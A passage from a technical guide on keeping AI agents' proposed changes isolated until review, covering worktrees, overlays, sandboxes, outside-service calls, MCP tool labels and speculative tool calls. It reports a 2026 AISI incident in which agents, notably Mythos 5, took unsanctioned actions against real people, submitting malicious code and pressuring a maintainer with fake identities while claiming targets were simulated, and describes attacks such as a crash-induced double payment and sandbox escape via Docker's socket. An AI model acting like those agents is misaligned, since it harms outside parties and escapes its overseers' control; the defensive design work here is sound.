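All these methods separate files, but running programs also affect one another in other ways. For example, a developer might run a bookshop's website on a laptop, with its development server on port 3000 and a PostgreSQL database alongside, while an agent works on the site in a clone.

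**Ports.** Each copy of the project needs its own port, a numbered address on a machine, because normally only one program can listen on a port. In *How to work with worktrees?*, Ingvar complained that agents in worktrees "always try to use same dev server on port 3000". In the bookshop, the live server already uses that port, so the agent's server may fail to start. The agent might then test the live site by mistake, see the old code and conclude that its fix doesn't work. It might also stop the live server to free the port. If the live server is off, the agent's version takes the port, and the developer's open browser tab shows unapproved code.

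**Databases.** The clone includes a settings file with the address of the laptop's database, so when the agent tests a migration in its private copy, the migration changes the tables that the live site uses. An overlay doesn't help either, because the database server runs outside it. `try` would show no changed tables, and discarding the command's changes wouldn't restore the tables. The agent needs a disposable database or a database branch. SQLite is an exception because it keeps the whole database in a file. If that file is in the project and the settings refer to it by a relative path, the clone has its own copy.

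**Sockets.** Programs on one machine often communicate through sockets, connection points that can appear as files. Making those files read-only doesn't prevent a program from connecting to them. On Linux, Aegis OS makes the machine's files read-only but leaves other agents' sockets visible, so it requires a secret token for each connection to its network proxy. Docker's control socket is especially dangerous because an agent that can reach it can have Docker start a new container with the live project attached.

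**Caches.** Local caches, like CI caches, can carry effects from one run to the next. Aegis OS keeps compiled Rust code outside the folder it restores after a rollback, so that the agent doesn't have to recompile everything. Its clones preserve each file's modification time, so a build tool that relies on those times could reuse output compiled from the rejected version because it is newer than the restored source. Zhao tested rollback with files too broken to compile, which wouldn't reveal this problem. Deleting the compiled output after a rollback avoids it.

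A reviewer who wants to try the new page before deciding can start a server in the clone. That server runs the proposal's start-up code, so it needs dummy passwords, as the trial edits for the trigger inventory did. The reviewer should open the page at a separate address instead of pointing the live server at the clone.

### Choosing where proposals wait

The easiest environment to work in is usually the least isolated one that still contains everything the code can affect. For a project whose tests only read files and do calculations, a worktree is probably enough. Once the code starts servers, uses a database or comes from someone the team doesn't trust, the extra work of a virtual machine is easier to justify.

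| Situation | Where to keep the proposal | Can the code run there? | What can still react | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short edits that are easy to judge by reading | Diff in memory | No | Language servers | No test results |
| Several agents on a trusted project | Git worktree | Yes, after setup | Git hooks, and anything outside the folder | Installing packages |
| One unfamiliar command on Linux | Overlay, with `try` | Yes | Databases and network services, unless the network is off | A short delay per command |
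| A long session that touches files across a Linux machine | YoloFS | Yes | Databases and network services | Installing a kernel filesystem |
| Many attempts at a project with uncommitted edits | Copy-on-write clone in a sandbox | Yes, if it has its packages | Local services that the sandbox can reach | Merging, and blocking the agent's other tools |
| Untrusted code, or code that needs its own servers | Virtual machine with a copy of the files | Yes | Whatever the team connects to it | Setup and memory |
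| Spreadsheets, slides and reports | StagedWorkspace or a similar tool | Yes, in its sandbox | Any service the sandbox can reach | Diffs for each file type |

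## Proposals that reach outside services

Local staging works because the user's machine controls the disk. But when a program sends a request over the network, another company's server acts on it and stores the result on its own disk, so deleting the local overlay or clone doesn't undo it.

Discarding only the local part of a change can even do damage. For example, a bookshop's website might send order confirmations through an outside mail company, identifying itself with a key (a long password for programs). The owner asks an agent to replace the key. Working in a clone of the project, the agent creates a new key at the mail company, writes it into the clone's settings, sends a test message and revokes the old key. The owner dislikes how the agent rearranged the settings file, rejects the change and deletes the clone. The live site still uses the old key, which the mail company no longer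 accepts, so customers stop receiving confirmations.

A harness can handle a call to an outside service in five ways. It can block the call, answer it with a simulated service, hold it until the user approves, ask the service for a dry run, or let it through and compensate afterwards by taking a second action to cancel the first.

### Blocking the call

Blocking is the only one of the five that requires no knowledge of the service. It has to cover every program the agent runs, because a script or a test can open connections without using the harness's web tools. An operating-system sandbox or a firewall outside the agent's virtual machine can do this.

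When its network calls are blocked, the agent can't download packages, read current documentation or do most of the bookshop's task, although it can write a script for the owner to run. If it sees only "connection timed out", it might spend a long time repairing a network that works, so the harness should report that a rule blocked the call.

Many teams compromise with an allowlist, a list of addresses that the agent's programs may contact. An allowlist limits where data can go but usually not what happens there. A site that hosts code for download may also accept uploads, and a download request can carry a stolen password in its URL. For packages, a mirror is safer. This is a server on the team's own network that holds copies of approved packages. It should serve only what it already has, because if it passes unknown package names on to the public registry, an agent can leak data by putting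 it in the name.

Agents with open outbound access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave the agents a cybersecurity challenge in virtual machines. It left internet access on, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the model makers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs by the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it opened a pull request with malicious code on a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

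No agent broke out of its virtual machine, so the file isolation worked. The attacked project's own review gate stopped the code. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unsanctioned activity on July 28, three days after it began. The conditions were unusually permissive, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work.

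AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. By October 1, it had tightened network controls and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI chose the stricter remedy of cutting off internet access for its most advanced models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

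### Answering with a simulated service

The harness can instead send the call to a stand-in that returns a plausible answer. In the bookshop example, a simulated mail company would issue a made-up key, accept the test message and report the old key as revoked. The agent could work through the whole task without the real mail company receiving anything. The owner could then review the list of calls along with the settings edit.

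Someone has to build the stand-in and update it when the real service changes. The stand-in also has to keep track of what the agent has already done. If the simulated company still accepts the old key after the agent revokes it, the agent will get no sign that it revoked the key before the site had switched to the new one.

Made-up answers can also end up in the real system. The agent writes the simulated key into the settings file, and if the owner approves that file unchanged, the live site will use a key that doesn't exist. The stand-in should return an obvious placeholder, such as `REPLACE_WITH_MAIL_KEY`, which the harness replaces with the real value at commit. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) deals with a similar problem by leaving an object's unique identifier and any generated name blank in a dry run, because the real request would produce different ones.

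A stand-in is no help when the agent needs a fact that only the outside service has, such as today's price for a flight.

A team also should not rely on the agent to know which services are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's analysis of the July incident, published in October, reports that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This happened both in the incident and in simulated replications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The harness or the network should therefore decide whether a call goes to the stand-in or the real service, and the agent should have no setting that changes this.

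### Holding the call until approval

To hold a call, the harness stores the complete request, shows it to the user and sends it only after approval. This is the closest match to keeping an edit as a diff in memory, and some evidence suggests that it helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

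The agent doesn't get a result while its call waits for review. For example, the bookshop's agent can't write the new key into the settings until the mail company has created it. The harness can pause the agent, which may mean interrupting the owner at each step. Alternatively, it can return a placeholder and hold every later call that depends on it. The owner can then review the whole sequence at once, but the agent has to plan the later steps without knowing whether the first one will succeed.

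Sometimes what the agent should do next depends on the outside service's reply. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of negotiation, in which the agent can't learn how the other side will react without sending an offer.

They also describe a trip with a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, an agent books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent's software cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the harness had held both calls, it could have added up the prices before sending either.

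Holding a booking for review is also risky, because the fare may rise or the last seat may sell while the user decides. Some services offer a quote or a temporary reservation to cover the wait. Requesting a quote reveals the traveler's plans to the company. A reservation also takes a seat or room off sale for other customers, so it isn't free of effects, but it expires on its own.

Approved calls to different companies still go out one at a time. If the harness crashes after booking the flight and before booking the hotel, the traveler has a flight but no hotel. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no harness can rule this out unless the services first prepare their bookings and then confirm them together.

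A harness can hold only the calls it can detect. If the agent runs a script that sends 30 requests, the harness detects only a single shell command. Holding therefore works best when a network block stops the agent's programs from reaching outside services directly and the harness sends approved calls itself.

### Asking the service for a dry run

A dry run gives more information than a held call because the real service checks the request. The service can report that a name is already taken or that the user lacks permission, which a stand-in might get wrong. But the request still has to reach the service, so even a perfect dry run has an effect if the provider is on the list of observers and its view includes the content of requests.

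The provider's own software may also act on the request. In Kubernetes, for example, a team can add services called admission webhooks, which Kubernetes contacts during a request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes the procedure as of version 1.35.

Suppose an agent wants to add an application to the bookshop's system, which has two helpers. One adds a standard label to every new application. The other checks that each application has an owner and also registers it in the accounting system. The agent sends the request as a dry run. Kubernetes calls the helpers that can modify the request, so the first adds its label. It then calls the helpers that can reject the request, including the second. Kubernetes then returns the application as it would have been saved, without saving it.

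If the second helper treated this like an ordinary request, the accounting system would now list an application that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Kubernetes has the author of each helper declare one of two values:

- `None` means that calling the helper never has side effects.
- `NoneOnDryRun` means that the helper may have side effects in an ordinary request but suppresses them when it receives one marked `dryRun: true`.

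The labelling helper can declare `None`. The accounting helper needs `NoneOnDryRun`, along with code that recognizes the mark and skips the registration.

If a helper that applies to the request has declared neither, Kubernetes refuses the dry run by design. The user gets no preview, but the alternatives are worse. Calling the helper might change the accounting system, while skipping it might produce a preview of a request the helper would have rejected. An agent that receives the refusal may try the real request next, so the harness should hold that request.

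Kubernetes can't verify the declaration, because it can't observe what the helper does besides answering the request. An author might correctly declare `None` for the labelling helper, and a colleague might later add a line that posts each new application to the team's chat. Unless someone also updates the declaration and the code, every dry run will then post a message about an application that nobody has approved.

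Even when `None` is accurate, the proposal isn't private, because the helper receives the whole object and may run outside the team's system, at another company's address. A team that counts this as an effect can use the command-line tool's `--dry-run=client` option, which prints the request without sending it. The `--dry-run=server` option submits the request for the full check. The client option is more private, but it can't show whether a helper would have changed or rejected the application.

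### Terraform's plan step

Terraform is HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and databases from configuration files. Its normal workflow has a plan step, which lists the changes the configuration would make, and an apply step, which makes them. A natural policy is to let an agent run the plan step freely and require approval only for the apply step.

But the plan step can run programs. Terraform reads the current infrastructure through providers, plug-in programs that usually contact outside services with the user's credentials. A configuration can also include an "external" data source, which runs a program of the author's choice to fetch a value, normally during the plan. That program is supposed to have no side effects, but Terraform doesn't enforce this.

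An agent that writes a Terraform configuration can choose a program that runs before the reviewer sees the plan. That program could delete files or send the credentials elsewhere. Kubernetes refuses a dry run when a helper hasn't declared support for dry runs, but Terraform doesn't require the program to declare anything. A team should run the plan in a sandbox, with read-only credentials and outbound access only to the services it needs. A reviewer should also read any new providers or external programs in the configuration before the plan runs.

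### Labels on outside tools

Many outside tools have no dry run, so a harness may have to decide from a tool's description whether to hold a call. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and it can attach four optional labels to each one:

| Label | What "true" means |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything |
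| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does |

As their names suggest, these are hints, and the protocol doesn't enforce them. They also leave out much of what a review gate needs. Trofimov and Novikov point out that no label shows whether a tool can hold an action, whether another call can reverse it, or who can see it before it is final.

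To find out how servers use the labels, Trofimov and Novikov contacted every remote server in the official MCP registry in July 2026. They collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the 4,838 servers that returned any, without calling the tools. They found at least one label on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers that users install on their own machines and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. Of these, 195 started and offered 2,766 tools in total.

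| Sample | Tools | Tools with no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of locally installed servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |

Afsar's earlier sample, hand-picked from reference and popular servers, gave 41.5%, so a team that checks only well-known servers will get too favorable an impression. In the random draw, servers labelled either all of their tools or none, so a harness can often determine whether a server's labels will be useful by checking its first tool.

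Applicable values for `destructiveHint`, the label that matters most for irreversible actions, are especially scarce. In the larger census, 65.8% of tools had a value for this label, but most of those were also labelled read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1% were labelled as possibly destructive.

A tool's description may also be wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers matched their code, and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. One example is a tool described as looking up the weather that also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Going by its description, an agent's owner might reasonably let the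 agent use such a tool without review.

Most of the inconsistencies were descriptions that misstated what a tool does, particularly by claiming more than the code could do, so well under 9.93% of tools have hidden side effects. Shi and colleagues compared code with descriptions, not with the four labels, so their figure doesn't measure how often `readOnlyHint` is wrong. It does show that developers misdescribe their own tools often enough to matter.

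Labels are still useful for adding restrictions. If a tool's author labels it destructive, the harness can safely hold every call to it. A "read-only" label shouldn't exempt a tool from review unless the team trusts the server or has checked the tool itself. The harness should treat unlabeled tools as able to change things.

### Allowing the call and compensating afterwards

Sometimes the agent can learn what it needs only if the harness lets the call through. If the user then rejects the proposal, the harness sends a compensating call, for example to cancel a booking or revoke a key. The agent gets real results and can keep working, but the effect has already happened by the time anyone reviews it.

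Compensation requires a second call that reverses the first, and many actions have no such call. A deleted photo may be unrecoverable, and a cancelled ticket may be non-refundable. Even a complete reversal doesn't undo what other people did in the meantime. If an agent sends a supplier an order and withdraws it an hour later, the supplier may already have bought the materials.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't send compensating calls to reverse changes that tools made to external services. For those changes, VS Code refers users to the services' own recovery controls. Restoring also removes the later turns of the conversation, which may contain the only list of what the user now has to reverse by hand, so it is worth copying that list first.

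The language model's provider is also an outside service, and its server may keep calculations from a discarded part of the conversation to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a set of 63 audited cases, in 25 of which these saved calculations changed a protected decision even though the new request did not include the discarded text.

Compensation is hardest when it is unclear whether the first call worked. Suppose the harness sends a bank a request to pay an invoice, and the connection drops before the response arrives. If the harness sends the request again, it may pay twice. If it records the payment as successful, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may receive money back for a payment that never happened. Resolving this requires support from the bank, such as a way to look up the payment or a guarantee that repeating the request won't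 pay the invoice twice.

Agents often handle such failures badly. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to reflect the full set of recordings, the estimated rate is 24.6%.

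Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Searching the log for repeated calls found only 75% of the duplications and 41% of all the harm.

### A key created twice

*Safe to Resume?* distinguishes two problems that can arise when a rollback erases the record of an action. An orphaned effect persists after the rollback has removed the information needed to track or reverse it. An effect replay happens when the restored agent treats an action as not yet done and performs it again.

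Replacing the bookshop's key can produce both. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint just before the agent asks for a new key. The mail company creates key A, but the harness crashes before it records the company's response.

| Event | What the agent's saved state says | Active keys at the mail company |
|---|---|---|
| Harness saves a checkpoint | No new key yet | Old |
| Mail company creates key A | No new key yet | Old, A |
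| Harness crashes and restores the checkpoint | No new key yet | Old, A |
| Agent asks again and gets key B | New key is B | Old, A, B |
| Agent revokes the old key | New key is B | A, B |

The second request is the effect replay, and key A is the orphaned effect. The task looks finished, and the website works. But key A can still send mail in the bookshop's name, and neither the agent nor the owner knows to revoke it. If the key ended up in a log before the crash, anyone who reads the log can use it.

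If the harness instead records the action before performing it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a key that doesn't exist, and the restored agent skips the request. *Safe to Resume?* tested both orders on 96 small tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, with a deliberate failure between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 tasks, and recording first did so in 93.

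These rates apply only when a crash happens at the worst moment, which should be rare. The researchers found that a rollback erased the record of an effect in only 2.3% of 1,735 ordinary benchmark runs, mainly because few of the tasks changed anything outside the agent's machine. An agent that mostly handles payments and email would have far more opportunities for this error.

A better solution is to make repeating the request harmless. Many payment services accept an identifier, often called an idempotency key, with each request. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the original result instead of acting again.

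An identifier meant to help a service recognize a repeated request fails if the language model makes it up. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. After the transfer succeeds, the agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed response crashes the agent. When the agent is restored to an earlier state, the model writes a different identifier for the same transfer, so the bank treats it as a new one and pays Bob again.

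The harness should therefore create the identifier itself and save it with the request before sending, in a log that a rollback leaves unchanged. After a rollback, it checks the log and reuses the identifier. It also has to reuse the saved request, because the model may word a new one differently.

If the mail company doesn't accept identifiers, the harness can put one in the new key's name, such as `website-task-0412`. Before requesting a key, it lists the existing keys and looks for that name. Services often show a key's secret part only once, so the harness may not be able to use key A after the crash, but it can revoke key A before requesting another.

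### Replacing the key with fewer risks

The bookshop can treat the four steps differently. The agent can first work in a clone with outbound access blocked and a simulated mail company. It produces a settings file with a placeholder and a list of the calls it would make. If the owner rejects the proposal at this point, the real mail company has received nothing.

After approval, the harness saves an identifier, creates the real key and puts it in the settings. It then sends the test message to the owner's address. If the message doesn't arrive, the harness restores the old settings and revokes the new key. This compensation undoes nearly everything, because the old key still works and no customer has depended on the new one.

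Revoking the old key should wait for a separate approval, perhaps a day later, because the mail company may be unable to restore it. Until then, the owner can check the mail company's records to see whether anything still uses the old key. A forgotten newsletter program might still be using it, and neither the clone nor the simulated mail company would have revealed that.

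## Tool calls issued before the agent has decided

In the examples so far, the agent had decided to make each call. Some harnesses also issue speculative calls, which run before the agent has decided it needs them, on the guess that it will. A review gate that waits for the agent's proposals can miss these calls because they may run before there is a proposal to review.

Harnesses guess an agent's next tool call to save time. An agent normally requests a call and waits for the result before working out its next step, so a two-minute test suite leaves the model idle for two minutes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AOSPEC* that, in recorded coding sessions, the 17% of calls lasting at least a second took up 97% of all tool time. If the harness guesses one of these slow calls correctly and starts it early, the result may be ready when the agent asks for it. If the guess is wrong, the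 harness discards the result and runs the call the agent chose.

### From a guess to a result

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. Suppose an agent working on the bookshop's website has just asked to search the code for a function.

While the search runs, a small language model predicts that the agent will run the tests next. A second model predicts the test results, so the first can predict the following call without waiting for the real ones.

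The harness starts the tests in a copy-on-write overlay, where their changes don't affect the agent's workspace. It records every file the tests read, every file they looked for and didn't find, and every change they make. It blocks effects that the overlay can't contain, such as sending data over the network.

The search then finishes, and the agent reads the result and chooses its next call. If it chooses something other than the tests, the harness discards the overlay. If it does ask for the tests, the harness makes four checks:

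- The agent's call is the same as the guessed one, including its arguments and working folder.
- Everything the guessed run read is still current.
- The recorded result is complete and unaltered, leaving aside details such as running time that differ on every run.
- The recorded changes can still be applied to the workspace.

If all four checks pass, the agent receives the result and the changes enter its workspace. Otherwise the harness discards the guessed run and runs the tests normally. In one session, the harness had run a syntax check on `src/logic.js` before the agent edited that file. The second of the four checks failed, so the harness repeated the syntax check on the new version.

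These checks do not use the predicted test report. If the prediction is wrong, the harness can still use the real result, but it drops any later guesses that relied on the prediction.

TomasuLLM never runs a guessed edit, because the small model would have to invent the text. It also waits for the agent to issue server restarts, final submissions and calls whose inputs it can't trace. If a test needs a freshly restarted server, the harness can prepare the overlay in advance, but it starts the test only after the real restart.

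Yu and colleagues call the last step a commit, but it requires only that the agent request the call, not that anyone approve it. A harness with a review gate has to keep the agent's request separate from the reviewer's approval. For example, if the user must approve every database migration, a guessed migration's changes must stay in the overlay until the user approves them, even if the agent has already requested that migration.

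### How well it works

Yu and colleagues measured average speed-ups of 1.31 times on 100 bug-fixing tasks, 1.35 times on 28 command-line tasks, and 1.27 times on 18 much longer software projects. At these rates, a task that used to take 10 minutes would take between 7.4 and 7.9 minutes. Speed-ups on the long projects ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 times, mainly because running tools took up a far larger share of the time in some projects than in others.

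The harness kept the results of 42% of the guesses it ran. The rest were wasted work, so the method uses a lot of extra compute. The guessing models used nearly as much GPU time as the main model, and the tools used 56% more processor time.

Yu and colleagues audited one call in ten on the long projects to see whether the harness ever kept a result it should have rejected. They found no such errors in 4,010 records, which puts the error rate below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden problems, such as a file that changed after a guessed run had read it, and the harness handled them all correctly. The agent solved 41.7% of the bug-fixing tasks with or without guessing.

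This is good evidence that the guesses don't corrupt the agent's work, but weaker evidence that dropped guesses leave no trace elsewhere, because the audit looked for wrong results that the harness had kept. The overlay and the network block protect outside observers, but only a few of the planted problems tested them.

### Other ways to guess

Guessing several calls ahead is difficult because each additional call is another chance to be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' recordings, a model correctly predicted the next call 20.9% of the time, three calls in a row 2.4% of the time, and five in a row 1.2% of the time.

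AOSpec, the system they built, therefore picks a slow call that the agent will probably make at some point, such as a full build, instead of trying to predict the whole sequence. It starts that call in an isolated copy. When the agent asks for the call, AOSpec checks that the request is identical and that the files are at the same version as when the guessed run began. The agent may have taken any number of steps in between, as long as they changed no files.

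This check is cruder than TomasuLLM's, but it doesn't require AOSpec to trace what each command reads. If the agent has corrected a spelling mistake in an unrelated text file, AOSpec discards the build, whereas TomasuLLM would discard it only if the build had read that file. AOSpec's version number covers only the file system, so Chen and colleagues exclude other inputs and effects. Calls whose effects AOSpec can't isolate are not eligible.

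AOSpec also predicts results and lets the main model work from them. While the tests are running, the model might start writing its next step as if they had all passed. AOSpec keeps that text only if the real output matches the prediction byte for byte, and runs none of the calls in it until the match is confirmed. In replays of recorded sessions, AOSpec reduced total time on average by 11.8% with a slow main model and 32.5% with a very fast one.

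*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) describes a system that accepts calls the main model never requested. The system finds sequences of calls that often occur together in successful past runs. During a new task, a small model runs ahead of the main model in an isolated copy of the environment. If the small model's calls follow one of these sequences and the main model requests the first call, the harness can add the remaining calls and their results to the agent's history without asking the main model about each one.

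On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, this cut the average time by 18.6% without changing the success rate. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, guessing one call at a time had already cut the average time by 40% with no loss. Accepting whole sequences increased the reduction to 45%, but the agent completed 68 of the 168 tasks instead of 70. That difference could easily be chance, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as approximate.

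They also checked how often the skipped calls were the ones the main model would have made. On 100 telecom tasks, they let the main model continue by itself and compared its choices with the sequences that had passed most of the system's rules. The two matched exactly in 310 of 343 cases, or 90.4%. The complete rules were stricter, and none of the 158 sequences the system accepted under them changed a task's outcome. This is a looser test than an exact match, because different sets of calls can lead to the same outcome.

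| System | What it guesses | What must match | Who chooses each accepted call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TomasuLLM | Calls it can isolate and trace | The call, and everything it read | The main model |
| AOSpec | Slow calls, and the results of calls | The call and the version of the files, or the exact result | The main model |
| Speculative Macro Commit | Sequences of calls | The first call, and a known pattern for the rest | The main model for the first, the harness for the rest |

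In the AppWorld tests, Speculative Macro Commit rejected irreversible or unknown calls by name but could still apply other changes to the live state. A reviewer who approves the first call in a sequence hasn't approved those changes. The harness should present each change as a separate proposal, or limit the method to calls that need no approval.

Some everyday coding tools also use speculation. Qwen Code, a coding agent, suggests what the user might type next. According to Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status*, it also has a speculation engine with a file overlay and a gate that restricts its tools. The developers audited this work and fixed more than 20 problems, including a way to bypass permissions, unsafe overlay behavior and timing-dependent errors. According to *Followup Suggestions*, part of Qwen Code's documentation, users can choose a separate, faster model for speculation.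 If a different company hosts that model, that company also sees the speculative requests.

### What a dropped guess gives away

An overlay can hold back a change to a file, but a web search has to reach the search company to return anything. Mohammadi and colleagues call a guessed call a "ghost tool call" if the agent never uses it but an outside observer could still notice it. They describe the resulting disclosure with four terms:

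- $S$, the issued trace, is the ordered list of all the calls that the harness sent.
- $C$, the committed trace, is the part of $S$ that the agent ended up using. "Committed" here means used, whether or not anyone approved the call.
- $O_i(S)$ is what observer $i$ can recover from the calls in $S$. $O_i(C)$ is what the same observer would have recovered if the harness had sent only the calls in $C$ from the start.
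- $\Delta_i$ is the exposure, or what the guessing added to that observer's view:

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C)$$

The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". If $\Delta_i$ is empty, the observer has received nothing extra. Checking whether it is empty is close to the test for an effect-free proposal, but applied to a dropped guess instead of a rejected proposal.

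Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The harness sends three calls within a quarter of a second, and the agent uses only the first.

| Call | Time sent | Query | Observer | Used? | Part of the exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 s | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Search company | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.15 s | "available apartments near me" | Search company | No | Yes |
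| 3 | 0.25 s | "current personal loan rates" | Loan-rate service | No | Yes |

Here $S$ contains all three calls and $C$ contains only call 1. The search company receives calls 1 and 2 but would otherwise have received only call 1, so its exposure is call 2. The loan-rate service would otherwise have received nothing, so its exposure is call 3. From these records, someone could conclude that the user is looking for a new home and may need to borrow money, although the user mentioned neither.

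Even the correct guess can affect the search company's records. Call 1 reached the company before the agent had decided to make it, so if the company records times, the recorded time is slightly earlier than it would otherwise have been.

### Why clean-up and read-only rules fail

The search company has already logged call 2 by the time the harness detects that the call was unnecessary, and the harness can delete only its own record.

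Computer processors also run instructions on a guess and discard the results when the guess is wrong. The Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, showed that the discarded work still left traces in the processor's memory cache, from which an attacker could recover secrets. Mohammadi and colleagues draw the same lesson for agents.

Restricting guesses to read-only tools doesn't help either, because all three calls in the lease example only look something up. A read-only call can disclose information in three ways. Its arguments may include the subject, as in the apartment search. Its destination may reveal the subject even if the query is empty, for example when an agent contacts a hospital's cancer records. Its timing, size and number of retries may also reveal information.

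The available remedies would have these effects in the lease example:

| What the harness does with guesses | Extra record at the search company | Extra record at the loan-rate service |
|---|---|---|
| Sends them unchanged | The apartment search | The loan query |
| Sends them, then deletes unused ones from its own log | The apartment search | The loan query |
| Sends only read-only calls | The apartment search | The loan query |
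| Rewrites them in vaguer terms before sending | A vague search | A vague request, which still suggests an interest in loans |
| Answers them with a local substitute | None | None |
| Waits until the agent decides | None | None |

### How much the guesses revealed

Mohammadi and colleagues first measured the leak in a test that fixed the calls the agent would use, so that only the guesses could affect the result. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive subject. They then showed Claude Opus 4.7 what the outside services had received and asked it to pick the subject from a list of 30. Picking at random would be right about 3% of the time.

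| Handling of guessed calls | Share of subjects recovered |
|---|---|
| No guessing | 0.44 |
| Guessing without controls | 0.97 |
| Scrubbing the record after the agent decides | 0.97 |
| Allowing only read-only tools | 0.97 |
| Allowing only tools on an approved list | 0.97 |
| Rewriting sensitive arguments before sending | 0.53 |
| Using a local substitute | 0.42 |

The calls the agent needed were alone enough to reveal the subject nearly half the time. Adding guessed calls more than doubled that share, and the three controls that left the outgoing calls unchanged had no effect on it.

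The leak was smaller in more realistic tests. When a language model planned the same 30 tasks, the share rose from 0.34 without guessing to 0.49 with it. On a larger set of 150 tasks with 150 possible subjects, it rose only from 0.080 to 0.104, a difference narrowly consistent with chance. The fixed-plan test shows that dropped guesses can leak a great deal, but we shouldn't expect such a large increase from every agent.

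However, the planner typically proposed eight guesses per task, and the agent never used 82% to 89% of them.

With the language model planning, rewriting reduced the share to 0.04 and local substitution reduced it to zero, both far below the 0.34 without any guessing. This is probably because the prototype kept the altered version even when the agent turned out to need the call. Mohammadi and colleagues confirm this for local substitution. Never sending the provider the real query protected privacy very well, but it also kept the agent from getting the real answer. They suggest sending the real call once the agent has decided to make it.

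A common filter that searches free text for personal details such as names performed no better than no filter. The subject of a call was usually in its structured parts, such as a search field or a web address, and a query about apartments, for example, contains no personal details to remove.

### The price of protection

Protecting privacy didn't clearly make the agent's answers worse. A language model scored the answers to 30 tasks under twelve ways of handling guesses, and the averages ranged only from 0.77 to 0.83, with overlapping margins of error. But the tools were simulated, so the test may understate how much vaguer queries would worsen the answers with a real search engine.

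The time savings were modest. With a real search service, guessing reduced the median time per task from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds, or 5.4%. Rewriting reduced it to 8.04 seconds, while local substitution raised it slightly, to 8.45 seconds. When each task involved at least three parallel calls, guessing saved 12.3%, rewriting 11.3% and local substitution 9.6%.

In a separate test on nine tasks, outside services received 11.7 calls per task with guessing, up from 1.4 without it. For many users, saving half a second won't be worth sending eight times as many queries to other companies.

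Mohammadi and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each call before it leaves the harness. It can allow the call, rewrite it, answer it locally, defer it until the agent decides, or block it. If the monitor lacks the information to choose, it defers or blocks the call. They prove that such a monitor keeps forbidden information out of $\Delta_i$ under three conditions. Everything that leaves the harness, including logs and retries, must go through the monitor. The labels for each call's sensitivity and destination must be correct. Rewriting and substitution must remove the information they are meant to remove.

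The prototype doesn't meet the second condition. Its labels for arguments matched those of Claude Opus 4.7 in only 31% of 394 cases, because it marked every argument as revealing the user's intent without reading it. This is the most restrictive label, so the mistakes favor privacy, but the tests provide little evidence about a monitor that has to tell sensitive queries from harmless ones.

Marking sensitive items as public is more dangerous than the reverse. In the 150-task test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately marked about a fifth of the sensitive items as public. The share of subjects recovered under local substitution then rose from zero to 0.078, about two thirds of the 0.116 recovered without any controls.

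### Confidence is a poor guide to safety

A wrong guess can also do direct damage if the call has external effects. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is reasonable to run such a call early only when the harness is very confident in its guess.

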